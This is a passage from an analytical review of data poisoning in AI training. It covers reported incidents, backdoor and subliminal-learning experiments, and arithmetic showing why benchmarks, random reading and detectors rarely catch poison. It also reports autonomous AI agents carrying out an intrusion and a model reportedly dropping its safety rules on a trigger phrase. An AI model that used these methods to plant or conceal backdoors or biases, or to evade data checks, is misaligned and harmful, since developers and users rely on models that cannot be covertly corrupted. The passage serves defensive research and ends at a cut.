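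Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, was a much more public case. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after users had got it to post racist and other abusive messages. The messages were public, so nobody had to examine the data to discover the problem. It is hard to say how much the model learned from users. Some of the posts only repeated what users had told Tay to say, which requires no training, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a comparison of the model before and after.

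### Tools that artists and protesters advertise

Other people have announced their poisoning openly. Nightshade is a free program that alters a picture so that it looks almost the same to a person but teaches an image generator the wrong meaning for a word. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nightshade* that earlier attacks typically required poison amounting to nearly 20% of the training set, which is impractical when the set contains billions of pictures. But only a small part of the set relates to any one word, so an attacker who targets a single word has far fewer clean pictures to outweigh and needs fewer poisoned ones.

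In the researchers' laboratory tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that attacking 250 prompts at once made the model's image generation collapse. A developer would certainly notice such a collapse, which also suits the researchers' purpose of discouraging companies from training on pictures without permission.

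The Week's *Nightshade* reports that people downloaded Nightshade more than 250,000 times within five days. That figure indicates demand for the tool, but not how many altered pictures people posted or whether any developer trained on them. Nobody has publicly shown that Nightshade changed a commercial image generator. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which the protection weakened when the people training a model adapted to it or enlarged the pictures first.

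Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, targets language models. Its organisers ask website owners to include hidden links that lead AI companies' crawlers to a nearly endless supply of faulty material, much of it code with logic errors. They say on their website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The news site Futurism repeats a claim by a source inside the project that its members work for major American AI companies.

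Zhang and colleagues tested whether such material would get through the filters that developers use. They examined code from Poison Fountain by hand and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples. They then ran the code through the public filters that developers used for the code model StarCoder2. Those filters check the form of a file, and the faulty files were well formed, so the filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

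They also searched for output from Poison Fountain and two "tarpits", programs that waste crawlers' time by trapping them in a maze of generated pages. Common Crawl held 564 different documents from three addresses. FineWeb contained one tarpit page, which a crawler had captured in early 2025, so it must have arrived in an update that Hugging Face added after the first release. These pages came from real campaigns and were in data that developers download, but their presence doesn't show that any model behaves differently because of them. The researchers knew where to look because people had posted the addresses on Reddit. The same search would have missed a similar service whose owner had kept its address secret.

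### The Pravda network

The most debated case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder found that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suspected that the operators were writing for machines rather than people. Its staff call this "LLM grooming", but in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* they describe influencing chatbots only as a "potential intent".

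A chatbot may repeat a claim from one of these articles because it found the article in a web search while answering a question, or because the model learned the claim during training. Only the second is poisoning of training data. A company can block a website from its chatbot's search results in minutes, but it may have to retrain the model to remove a learned claim.

Most of the evidence comes from chatbots' answers, which can't easily show whether a claim came from training data or from a web search. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Several of these chatbots search the web. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard's researchers said that the network's articles were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western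 AI systems", which would be true in either case.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions in Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, repeating each question four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, for not publishing all of them, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation.

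Almost all the citations came in response to very specific questions about stories that reputable media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics on which a search finds little except unreliable pages. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions.

That is a good argument against the idea that the network has corrupted chatbots in general. It is less convincing against targeted poisoning, which would also have the most effect on narrow topics where a model has little else to learn from. Citations are a poor measure of training because they mostly reflect what a chatbot found on the web. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About 14 of the 21 false answers came from Gemini, while almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini's errors might have come from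 training, other websites or hallucination.

In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at DFRLab, part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, examined training data directly. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived roughly 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site, up from 37 a year earlier. That is still tiny compared with the roughly two billion pages in each Common Crawl release. The researchers couldn't test whether a model had learned from the network's articles, because the model they used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cutoff of December 2023, and most of the articles appeared after that.

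They could test older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site that was part of a covert Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

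DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT article shows that propaganda can get through a large company's filters and into a model, but not that anyone put it online for that purpose, since RT also writes for human readers. The model's failure to recite text from the other site doesn't prove that Meta had removed that site, because a model may be influenced by text it can't recite. Public evidence shows that chatbots sometimes find and cite the Pravda network's pages and that Common Crawl contains many of them, but it doesn't show that those pages have changed a trained model.

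At least one team of developers has vetted its training data for deliberate manipulation. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how they removed the Pravda network's sites from the data for a multilingual language model, and they knew of nobody who had filtered state propaganda in this way before. They could do this because a French government agency had exposed the network in February 2024 and the EU had since put its sites under sanctions.

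### Shared datasets in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case from these two years of an outsider secretly poisoning a shared or fine-tuning dataset and thereby changing a released model, though several reports come close.

In July 2026, intruders broke into part of Hugging Face's computer systems. According to Mitchell's *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset in the company's data-processing system. The attackers used the dataset to get into the computers, not to poison a model. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and gained access to some internal datasets and passwords or keys, but that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public datasets.

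The closest match is an anonymous confession, Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset*. The writer claims to have uploaded 1,050 programming examples in October 2025, 50 of them with a backdoor. The dataset supposedly stayed online for six months and had 2,400 downloads before the writer reported it and Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours. Nobody appears to have confirmed any of this. The writer complains of finding no way to view sample rows before downloading a dataset, although Hugging Face has offered such previews for years. Even if the story is true, some of the downloads may have been automatic, and the writer doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on the data.

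Lakera, a company that sells AI security products, lists two more cases from 2025. In one, instructions hidden in public code reportedly gave a DeepSeek model a backdoor. In the other, many posts on X reportedly taught xAI's Grok 4 to drop its safety rules in response to a particular phrase. Lakera calls the posts only the "likely cause" and doesn't quote either developer confirming its explanation. A model might also respond to such a phrase because it found the posts through a web search.

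Harmful material does reach commercial models by some route. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested four models released in 2024 on ordinary programming tasks and found that, on average, 4.24% of the code they produced contained malicious web addresses. The paper concludes that scam sites have contaminated training data on a large scale. But criminals build scam sites to cheat people, so the addresses may have entered the training data by accident, much as links to illegal images entered LAION.

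### Why the known cases are the easy ones

Nobody in these cases discovered a carefully hidden attack by examining a training set. Tay's abuse appeared in public, and so many VirusTotal samples arrived that they stood out. The people behind Nightshade and Poison Fountain advertised what they were doing. Outside investigators exposed the Pravda network because it was publishing millions of articles, and only afterwards searched Common Crawl for its pages. The anonymous survey respondents who reported poisoning had also noticed something wrong.

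Known cases of tampering are a skewed sample, because an attack enters the record only if somebody notices it and makes it public. The record therefore leaves out the attacks that worked as intended. Outsiders can search Common Crawl or FineWeb, but they can't search data that a company keeps private. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists what developers have disclosed about well-known models' training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI named only broad kinds of source, and for Llama 2, Meta gave no breakdown by source.

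To see how little a short list of incidents can tell us about whether attacks are rare or merely missed, suppose that attackers have secretly poisoned either five shared datasets or 100, and that the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. Let *q* be the probability that any one attack comes to light, independently of the others. The probability that none does is (1 − *q*)⁵ if there were five attacks and (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰ if there were 100. By Bayes' rule, the probability that there were only five, given that nobody has found any, is

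(1 − *q*)⁵ / [(1 − *q*)⁵ + (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰]

| Chance that an attack comes to light (*q*) | Chance of an empty record with 5 attacks | Chance of an empty record with 100 attacks | Probability of 5 attacks, given an empty record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.003% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 52% |

If one attack in ten is discovered, having no attacks on record practically rules out that 100 took place. If only one in a thousand is discovered, the same record raises the probability that those 100 attacks didn't happen from 50% to just 52%, so someone who already believed attacks were common has almost no reason to change their mind.

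A single discovery can be much more informative. At *q* = 1%, finding exactly one attack would raise the probability of 100 attacks from 50% to about 89%, so it matters whether reports like Lakera's are true. The anonymous confession wouldn't count as a discovery, since it came from the poisoner, but it would suggest that *q* is low for small datasets on Hugging Face. Even that inference suffers from selection, because someone whose poisoned dataset was taken down the next day would have had little reason to confess.

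The value of *q* also depends on the attack, and is probably high for availability poisoning and low for backdoors. If the people who notice tampering don't disclose it, it stays out of the public record.

### The case for thinking attacks are rare

One reason sceptics have for doubting the danger, whatever the incident record shows, is that AI companies filter, clean and review their data, as TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested this by simulating an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a sample from Common Crawl. When they replaced these comments with poisoned text in private copies of those pages, 71.9% of it survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5%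 of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% of attempts. Text in online advertisements would not get in, because it doesn't appear in the part of the page that crawlers save.

However, pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters weren't singling out poison. And 0.13% of Common Crawl is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training set. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, enough to plant a backdoor in one experiment. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this. Websites might well block the comments or delete them before a crawler arrived, but the simulation did not test this.

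A second reason is that one web page has little influence on a model that learns from billions, and later training may weaken that influence. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data containing claims that favoured one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. If this trend continues, ordinary fine-tuning might remove most of such a bias from the far larger models that companies sell, but nobody can be sure of that from tests on models this small.

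The sceptics' best argument may be that attackers have easier methods than poisoning. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, that is too fast for training, so the chatbots must have found the page through a search. A propagandist who can get the same result in a day has little reason to poison a model that may not appear for a year. Alyukov and colleagues add that hostile groups mostly use AI for routine work, such as translating texts and writing phishing messages.

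But a false web page works only while it stays online and the chatbot keeps finding it, and users can often see the link. An attacker who wants a security flaw in a bank's software can't get it that way. TechRadar makes a similar exception for hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose models often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. A smaller dataset also makes the attacker's job easier. Fifty bad examples would be a negligible share of FineWeb's billions of pages, but nearly 5% of a fine-tuning set like the one in the anonymous confession.

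## Experiments in which poisoning leaves performance scores unchanged

Researchers can't count attacks that went unnoticed, but they can poison a dataset themselves, train a model on it and check whether the model's scores change. They often find little change, which simple arithmetic can explain.

### Why averages hide rare behaviour

A benchmark score is an average over test questions, so behaviour that none of the questions brings out can't affect it, as with the spam filter's F1 score. A backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the questions won't change the score unless training on the poisoned examples also damages the model in some other way.

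Targeted poisoning without a trigger may change a few answers. Suppose a model answers 95% of 10,000 questions correctly. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary if the benchmark's makers had happened to choose other questions of the same kind, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.22 percentage points

If poison turns 20 questions on one topic from right to wrong, accuracy falls by 0.2 points, which is within the noise.

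Developers usually give the old and new models the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Chance still affects the comparison, because two training runs on the same data produce models that disagree on some questions. If 200 answers change between runs, and each is equally likely to get better or worse, the net change has a standard deviation of √200, or about 14 questions. A loss of 20 or more would then happen by chance about 8% of the time.

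Anyone who scored the poisoned topic separately would easily see the fall. But the developer doesn't know which topic that is, and the benchmark may not cover it. If one question in 10,000 concerns the topic, a benchmark of 1,000 randomly chosen questions has a 90% chance of containing none.

Loss is also an average, taken over all the tokens in a batch, the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that put 250 poisoned documents into 260 billion tokens of training text. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so they made up 0.00016% of the text. With batches of about 2.1 million tokens, a size the researchers used in a related experiment, roughly one batch in 500 would contain a poisoned document. Even if the loss on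 every token in that document were 10 higher than usual, the batch average would rise by only 0.008. Loss on ordinary text is typically around 2 or 3 and varies from batch to batch, so nobody would spot such a rise on a graph. A fluent false statement might not raise the loss at all, because it is about as predictable to the model as a true one.

Researchers first demonstrated this kind of attack with pictures. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained image classifiers that did about as well as clean ones on ordinary pictures but misread those with a trigger, such as a traffic sign with a sticker on it. The poisoned training pictures had wrong labels, so a careful person could have caught them. In *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues kept every label correct, as with the parrot picture with faint noise added. They aimed to change the model's answer for a single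 chosen picture. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, one wrong answer lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

### False medical information

A poisoned language model can do harm without anyone entering a trigger. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They inserted false medical information into The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, and found that even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients.

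The researchers poisoned some medical concepts and left others alone as controls. Depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the concepts that appeared most often in The Pile, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest, according to the paper's supplement. As with Nightshade, an attacker who lies about a rarely mentioned medicine has fewer accurate texts to outweigh. Such a lie is also unlikely to change a model's score on a general medical benchmark, which may have only one question about that medicine or none.

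Alber and colleagues also developed a way to check a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as relationships, for example that a certain medicine treats a certain disease. Because it checks answers rather than training data, this method can catch a false claim even if nobody knows which training documents caused it. But it can only confirm relationships that are in the database, so it may flag a correct statement that the database lacks. It suits medicine better than a field like politics, where people would disagree about what belongs in the database.

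### How few documents are enough

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. At random places in the training data, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

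The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

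The same 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the larger amount of clean text. If they are right, a developer can't neutralize the poison simply by adding more data.

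Without the trigger, these models still wrote coherent text, but the researchers compared benchmark scores only in smaller experiments. In one, they resumed training from a published copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved near the end of its training. They trained it on five batches of text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, then on 995 clean batches. The five batches were again only about 0.0035% of the full training run, but they contained more than 5,000 poisoned texts, far more than 250 documents.

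| Benchmark | Original model | Poisoned model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 32.9% | 32.6% | −0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.5% | 68.7% | +0.2 |
| LAMBADA | 68.8% | 69.1% | +0.3 |
| LogiQA | 23.0% | 22.0% | −1.0 |
| PIQA | 75.8% | 75.6% | −0.2 |
| SciQ | 91.1% | 91.7% | +0.6 |
| WinoGrande | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | 49.6% | 49.7% | +0.1 |

The largest change was a one-point drop on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. But when Souly and colleagues tested the original model themselves, their score differed from the published one by 1.5 points. The poison therefore changed the score less than ordinary differences in how people run the test do.

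The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones they needed. Results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

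### Ten examples in a thousand

Most users will never enter a backdoor's trigger, so Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, studied targeted poisoning that takes effect whenever a user asks for a certain kind of text. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples covering 20 tasks and ten poisoned examples of another task, such as writing a poem from a title. Each poisoned answer mentioned a year, animal, place or person chosen by the attacker. In the poem task, an attack succeeded if the model mentioned it in a new poem. A stray year in a poem does little harm, but an attacker could presumably use the same method to promote a product or a politician.

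Across 16 versions of the attack on the poem task, the average success rate was 38.8%. With the version that worked best on each model, the success rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models and reached 91.5% for one. When the models did unrelated tasks, the chosen words appeared in 0.47% of their answers on average, so a developer who tested only those tasks would probably see nothing odd.

Sun and colleagues then tested 12 models on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge before and after fine-tuning them on poisoned data. They used a version of the attack that made models mention a particular year and succeeded 64.5% of the time on average. Qwen-3-8B, for example, went from 72.9% to 72.6% on MMLU, from 74.9% to 76.8% on HellaSwag and from 56.6% to 56.3% on ARC-Challenge. Across all 36 comparisons, scores moved up or down by an average of 1.0 point, and about half of them rose. The paper's summary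 says that scores dropped by at most one point, but its detailed results include falls of more than two points. The largest change was a rise of 3.4 points.

The models sometimes learned a general rule instead of copying the poisoned examples. When any year was acceptable, the ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models produced an average of 39, and 82% of these had never appeared in the poison. If a user reported a strange year in a poem, the developer could search the fine-tuning data for that year and find nothing. With names, the models mostly repeated the two or three people they had seen, and the corresponding success rate was only 12.7%.

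The clean examples included no poems, which probably helped the attack, because everything the model learned about poems during fine-tuning came from the poison. In a real dataset with hundreds of clean poems, ten poisoned ones might have much less effect. The choice of task probably helped too, since the average success rate fell to 12.3% when the task was to write a story around supplied facts, which leaves less room for anything else. In the versions with one fixed word or name, the researchers wrote it in capital letters, so anyone who opened one of the ten poisoned examples would probably have noticed it.

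### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In other experiments, reading the poisoned examples would not reveal the poisoning, because nothing in them mentions the behaviour that the model learns. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that a "teacher" model that has been given a preference, for example for owls, can pass it on to a "student" model that trains on its output, even when that output is as neutral as sequences of numbers.

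Cho and colleagues base their explanation on a mathematical approximation:

log *P*(*r* | *x*, *s*) ≈ ψ(*s*) · φ(*x*, *r*)

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives response *r* to request *x* under instruction *s*. The function ψ turns the instruction into a list of numbers, φ does the same for the request and response together, and the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results. An instruction to love owls therefore slightly changes the probability of every response, including those about other subjects. The student trains on thousands of responses that are all shifted slightly in the same direction, and the effects add up.

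A signal can be invisible in each text but strong in the whole collection. Suppose the hidden instruction makes each of 3,700 stories 1% more likely than it would otherwise have been. Nobody could tell from one story that the instruction existed, but the complete collection is about ten quadrillion (1.01³⁷⁰⁰) times more likely with the instruction than without it.

Cho and colleagues tested whether social prejudice could spread in this way. They weakened a teacher model's safety training, instructed it to treat a stereotype as fact, and had it write stories and computer code on ordinary subjects. They then removed any text that mentioned the stereotyped group, first with a keyword search and then with another language model that looked for indirect references. They fine-tuned student models on the remaining text, which for stories meant at most 3,700 examples per stereotype. Unlike the other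 researchers, they took all the fine-tuning data from the biased teacher, so 100% of it was poisoned.

They measured prejudice with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about situations in which the text doesn't say who did something. The right answer is always "unknown". If a model gives *S* stereotyped answers and *A* answers that go against the stereotype, its bias score is

100 × (*S* − *A*)/(*S* + *A*) × (1 − accuracy)

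Every wrong answer is either stereotyped or the opposite, so the formula reduces to 100 × (*S* − *A*)/*n*, where *S* is the number of stereotyped answers, *A* is the number of opposite ones and *n* is the number of questions. A model that gives 30 stereotyped answers, 10 opposite ones and 60 correct ones scores 20.

After Llama-3.1-8B trained on stories from a teacher model instructed to regard Muslims as dangerous, its score for that prejudice rose from 2.4 to 48.8. The published scores for this stereotype are consistent with a test of only 82 questions, but the rise is still far too large to be due to chance. Averaged over four stereotypes, training on stories raised scores by 25.2 points in Llama, 19.5 in Mistral-7B and 16.4 in OLMo-2-7B. Training on code raised them less, by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's effect because the researchers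 reported the highest value reached at any point they tested during training.

The prejudice also appeared in the models' free-form answers. The share that another language model classified as biased rose by 26 to 62 percentage points for the three stereotypes tested.

The transfer often failed when the teacher and student belonged to different model families. Data from an OLMo teacher raised the OLMo student's average bias score by 13.5 points, while data from a Llama teacher lowered it by 2.7. The Mistral student's score rose by 19.3 points with a Mistral teacher and by 6.6 with a Llama teacher. But stories from the Llama teacher raised the score for prejudice against Muslims by 23.2 points in both Mistral and the much larger Qwen3-32B. So using text from another family's model reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and a developer who downloads a public dataset may not know which model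 wrote it.

The transfer also failed when the teacher wrote solutions to mathematical problems. The largest increase in any test was 2.5 points, and Llama's bias fell for all four stereotypes. Cho and colleagues think such solutions leave the teacher too little choice of words to carry the signal. A teacher with intact safety training didn't pass on the prejudice either, even with the same instruction. Its stories lowered the student's bias score by 3.4 points, while the weakened teacher's stories raised it by 21.6 points at the same stage.

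### Scores that did fall

The attack by Cho and colleagues probably changed benchmark scores by more than they claim. They report that accuracy on three benchmarks changed by only about 0.1 points, so a developer checking these scores would miss the attack. But one of the benchmarks, MBPP, has 500 programming problems in its standard test set, so a single problem is worth 0.2 points. The reported changes on it are smaller than that, at 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05. These numbers make more sense as fractions, which would mean changes of 4, 3 and 5 percentage points.

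If the other figures are also fractions, Llama's accuracy fell by 12 points on the science questions in ARC and 9 points on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. OLMo lost 10 and 5 points, and Mistral lost 3 on each. Many developers would notice a 12-point fall, but they might well blame it on fine-tuning a model on thousands of short stories. They could be right, because the comparison is with models that had no fine-tuning. So although the experiment is good evidence that innocent-looking text can carry a prejudice, it is poor evidence that scores stay the same when it does.

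A falling score can also mislead in the other direction. Souly and colleagues tested one of their poisoned Llama models, whose fine-tuning set had 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. On 100 questions from each benchmark, its accuracy was well below the original model's:

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
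|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Fine-tuning on clean data lowered the scores even more than fine-tuning on poisoned data, so the drop from the first column to the last is not evidence that the poison damaged the model. The scores fell partly because the fine-tuning examples had free-form answers, which made the models worse at replying with the letter of a multiple-choice option. A developer choosing between the two fine-tuned models by these scores would have picked the poisoned one.

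One weakness in the results of Sun and colleagues is that they compared their poisoned models with the originals but not with models fine-tuned on the same clean examples. If clean fine-tuning would have raised a score by two points and the poison lowered it by two, the score would appear unchanged. The missing comparison makes it harder to measure the poison's effect. It matters less for judging whether a developer would notice the poisoning, because a developer with only one dataset has no clean version to compare either.

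Whether a score changes also depends on what the developer measures. BBQ would have exposed the prejudiced models, and a few dozen poems might have exposed many of the models that kept mentioning a certain year. A developer could find either problem by testing the right subject, but to find a backdoor, the developer must also include the trigger in the test.

### Whether later training removes the poison

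Companies usually train a language model further after pre-training to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If this training removes the effects of poisoning, it matters less that poisoning left performance scores unchanged in an experiment, because the finished model may be safe anyway.

When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the backdoors slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the poisoned texts had been distributed, but the researchers had only three cases to compare, so they drew no conclusion about why. In Llama, they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

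Clean training also made the backdoor slightly harder to discover by accident. Immediately after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made Pythia switch to German too. Further clean training largely stopped these unintended switches, while the backdoor itself faded more slowly.

The researchers also imitated safety training, the stage at which companies train models to behave well. They trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers to teach them not to reply in German. About 100 examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and the same kind of training brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, these examples targeted exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted. That is reasonably realistic for a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, since companies train against that anyway. But the experiment gives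 little evidence about whether safety training would remove a false claim about an obscure medicine, because nobody would think to write examples correcting it.

Souly and colleagues point out that earlier experiments disagree about whether backdoors survive later training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), backdoors that produced gibberish survived, but most of those that made models obey harmful requests did not. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but they had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, not during pre-training. These results don't settle whether a backdoor planted in web text would remain in the finished model.

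The fine-tuning method also affects how well poisoning works. For most of their tests, Sun and colleagues used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. When they instead trained all the parameters of three models, the attack's average success rate fell from 43.1% to 4.7%, while benchmark scores stayed about the same. They think spreading the changes over more parameters weakens the poison's effect.

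But they also set the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, ten times lower for full training than for LoRA. Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried with GPT-3.5-turbo and 90 at the lowest. The lower rate may therefore explain part of the difference between LoRA and full training. Either way, settings chosen for unrelated reasons may protect some developers, who may lose that protection when they switch to a method that needs less computing power.

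### How closely the experiments resemble practice

Grosse and colleagues criticised researchers for assuming that attackers control too much of the training data. That criticism doesn't apply to Souly and colleagues, who used 250 poisoned documents, but their experiment was still easier than a real attack. They put the documents directly into the training data, whereas poison on the web has to get through crawling and filtering first, and filters are more likely to discard gibberish than well-written text. They also say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, from poisoned data to a model that has gone through realistic later training.

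The researchers trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, while FineWeb alone has 15 trillion, nearly 58 times as many. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed almost constant over the range they tested, but it might not over a much larger one. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, and the researchers leave open whether an attacker would need more examples to teach a complicated one, such as acting maliciously only in certain situations while operating software.

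The fine-tuning experiments are closer to practice. Someone who publishes a fine-tuning dataset can put ten bad examples among 1,000 without breaking into anything. The anonymous writer claimed to have put 50 in a Hugging Face dataset this way. Even a dataset that is 100% poisoned, as in the work of Cho and colleagues, is realistic if a developer downloads an entire set of machine-written stories from one publisher. The attack also requires the developer to fine-tune a model from the same family as the one that wrote the stories, which is harder for the attacker to arrange.

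In all these experiments, the researchers also had an advantage over any real developer, because they knew what they had planted and could measure it directly. A developer who suspected that one of 10,000 topics was poisoned, but didn't know which, would need 200,000 questions to ask 20 about each, or about 14 times as many as there are in MMLU.

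## Tests of spot checks, filters and scanners

A developer who can't test a finished model on every topic that might be poisoned can check the training data instead. The simplest way is to read some of it.

### Reading at random

Suppose that a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted a backdoor in the pre-training experiment by Souly and colleagues. One document in 400,000 is then poisoned. Someone who reads *n* documents chosen at random will meet at least one of the 250 with a probability of about

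1 − (1 − 0.0000025)^*n*

Reading 10,000 documents gives a 2.5% chance of coming across a poisoned one. Raising the chance to 95% requires reading about 1.2 million. At one minute per document, that would take 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work.

The reader also has to recognise a poisoned document when they see one. A reader who recognises only half of them would have to read 2.4 million documents for the same 95% chance. Anyone who doesn't know a rare medicine will miss an invented side effect, and a reader who does spot the error has little reason to suspect an attack, since the web is full of honest mistakes. Several pages with the same error would look more suspicious, but someone who reads 10,000 documents has only about a one in 3,300 chance of seeing two or more of the 250 poisoned ones.

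### False alarms

A program can read all 100 million documents. If it catches 90% of the poison and has a false-positive rate of 1%, it will flag 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned. Someone reading the flagged documents would need about 74 hours on average to reach each poisoned one, compared with over 6,600 hours when reading at random. Reading every flagged document would still take one person more than eight years. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 440,000.

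A developer can also delete everything the program flags without reading it. This removes 1% of the data and leaves 25 poisoned documents. The attack by Souly and colleagues failed even with 100, so a detector that is much too inaccurate to prove tampering may still prevent the damage.

However, this only works if the detector catches 90% of a kind of poison the developer has never seen. If it catches half, 125 documents remain, and an attacker who plants 2,500 documents will still have 250 left after a 90% cut. The deleted 1% is also unlikely to be random, because a program that looks for unusual text will mostly delete writing in dialects, on specialised subjects or in odd formats, and the model will get worse at those. A developer who deletes flagged documents unread also won't learn of the attack and so can't warn other users of the corpus.

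Using two detectors helps if they make different mistakes. If they had the same error rates and their errors were independent, the documents flagged by both would include about 203 poisoned ones and 10,000 clean ones, which one person could read in about a month. In practice, detectors that measure similar things tend to be wrong about the same documents.

### Filters and outlier tests

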